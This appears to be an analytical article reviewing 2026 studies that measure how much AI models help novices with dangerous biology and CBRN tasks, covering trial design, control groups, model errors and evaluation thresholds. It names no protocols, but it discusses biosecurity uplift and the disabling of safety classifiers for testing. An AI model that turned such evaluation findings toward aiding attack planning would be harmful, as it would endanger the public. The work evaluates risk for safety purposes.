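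The answer also depends on how we measure the gain. Suppose AI raises everyone's odds of success by half. A novice's chance might rise from 5% to 7%, and a trained person's from 40% to 50%. A trial in novices would measure the relative effect correctly, but it would show an absolute gain of only 2 percentage points when trained people gain 10. A cancer trial that excludes frail patients can similarly miss some of a drug's harm.

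It is also unclear whether making people work alone raises or lowers the measured effect of AI help. One member of a team might be good at getting help from AI and share it with the others, but a team with a skilled biologist might need less help from AI. METR notes that trials of expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

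A longer trial could narrow or widen the gap between the groups. Half the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, but the internet group didn't reach half until day 45. On a task that most people eventually manage, more time would let the internet group catch up. On the harder tasks, it might let the AI group, which was ahead in the early steps, finish the work.

### What the control group could use

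Giving the control group internet access almost certainly made the measured uplift smaller than it would have been against a control group with no help. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Internet access is a fair baseline if the question is what AI adds for an attacker who already has the internet.

Giving the control group good materials can reduce the measured benefit of AI. In a computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped novices in seven of eight sets of tasks. In the eighth, a virus design task, everyone received the key scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58% while those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed most of AI's advantage. That is plausible, but some models also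 refused to help with this task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

Blocking AI summaries in the internet group probably had the opposite effect, making the gap wider than it would be in a comparison with people using an ordinary search engine. Four members of the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions.

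Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a very different control. The company asked a few novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either its new model, Beam, or the control, a rival model called Kimi K3. No group used only the internet, so the trial can show whether Beam adds to the risk from Kimi K3, but not how much more either model helps than a search engine does. PRECISION had the same limitation because it had no placebo group.

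Reflection nonetheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores offer some support for this, since one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points and the others earned very few. But a trial this small, with one participant so far ahead of the rest, cannot establish that a model gives no help.

### Wrong advice from the models

Many people read the low success rates as proof that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained from laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio and RAND, checked this explanation against participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA task.

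Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, though many of them had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Because only 12 went on to succeed, laboratory skill had looked like the main obstacle.

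That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that a model that gave less bad advice could have helped more than the trial showed.

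Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial therefore plausibly understates what newer models would add, though nobody can calculate the size of the gap from transcripts. METR counted four frontier models launched during the trial.

Participants may also have got less out of the models than practised users would. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

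The trial's other design choices probably matter less, or their effect is harder to predict.

| Choice | Effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Turning off safety classifiers | Plausibly raises it, but perhaps not by much. About 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. |
| Supplying the laboratory and materials | Unclear. More people could succeed in both groups, but AI had no chance to help them set up a laboratory. |
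| Splitting up and simplifying the tasks | Unclear. Nobody had to combine the steps into one project, where AI might help with planning or its errors might build up. |
| Banning study outside the sessions | Unclear. Both groups lost time in which to learn. |

### Plans and answers on a computer

Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period as those in Hong and colleagues' study, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but found a much larger benefit. Their 57 participants were novices in biology, though some had experience testing language models. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

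AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without. Experts without AI scored 31%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

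Models working alone also averaged 41% on that test, and on most of the others the best model beat the novices who were using AI. This helps explain the gap between the two studies, because people can submit a model's answer to a written question but have to carry it out themselves in a laboratory. Since the models were largely the same, the difference in tasks is a better explanation than the strength of the AI, although the participants differed too.

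Written tasks do not always produce a large effect. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon. One group used a pre-release AI model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third wrote a plan with internet search and then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which people had used AI.

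They found no material uplift in biology. The only clear uplift was in the radiological plans. The company then added protections, and when the researchers tested the model again, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The biology finding agrees more with Hong and colleagues' main result than with Zhang and colleagues'. But writing a convincing plan is a different skill from answering a factual question, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they would have worked.

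The definition of "material" was also strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least a tenth of the scoring range. It also had to appear both in plans that people wrote with AI from the start and in plans they revised with it. A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing, but did not improve finished plans, would not have qualified. The rule reduces the risk of false alarms when researchers compare so many scores, but it also misses some real help.

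### The case for testing novices in a laboratory

Novices are a sensible group to study because they far outnumber trained virologists. If AI could give them the skills they lack, many more people could attempt an attack. METR argues that the trial also settled a dispute about how much novices can do without AI, so a future trial that finds a larger uplift will be easier to interpret.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, but only one in 15 completed all the core tasks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result fits that view, but the low completion rate for the full set of tasks shows that novices who can manage one technique often fail when they need several.

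A larger uplift in the laboratory would not necessarily increase risk by the same proportion, since an attacker also needs intent, materials and a way to avoid being caught. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift.

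The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, so companies cannot repeat it for every model. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests developers can run before each release. METR acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.
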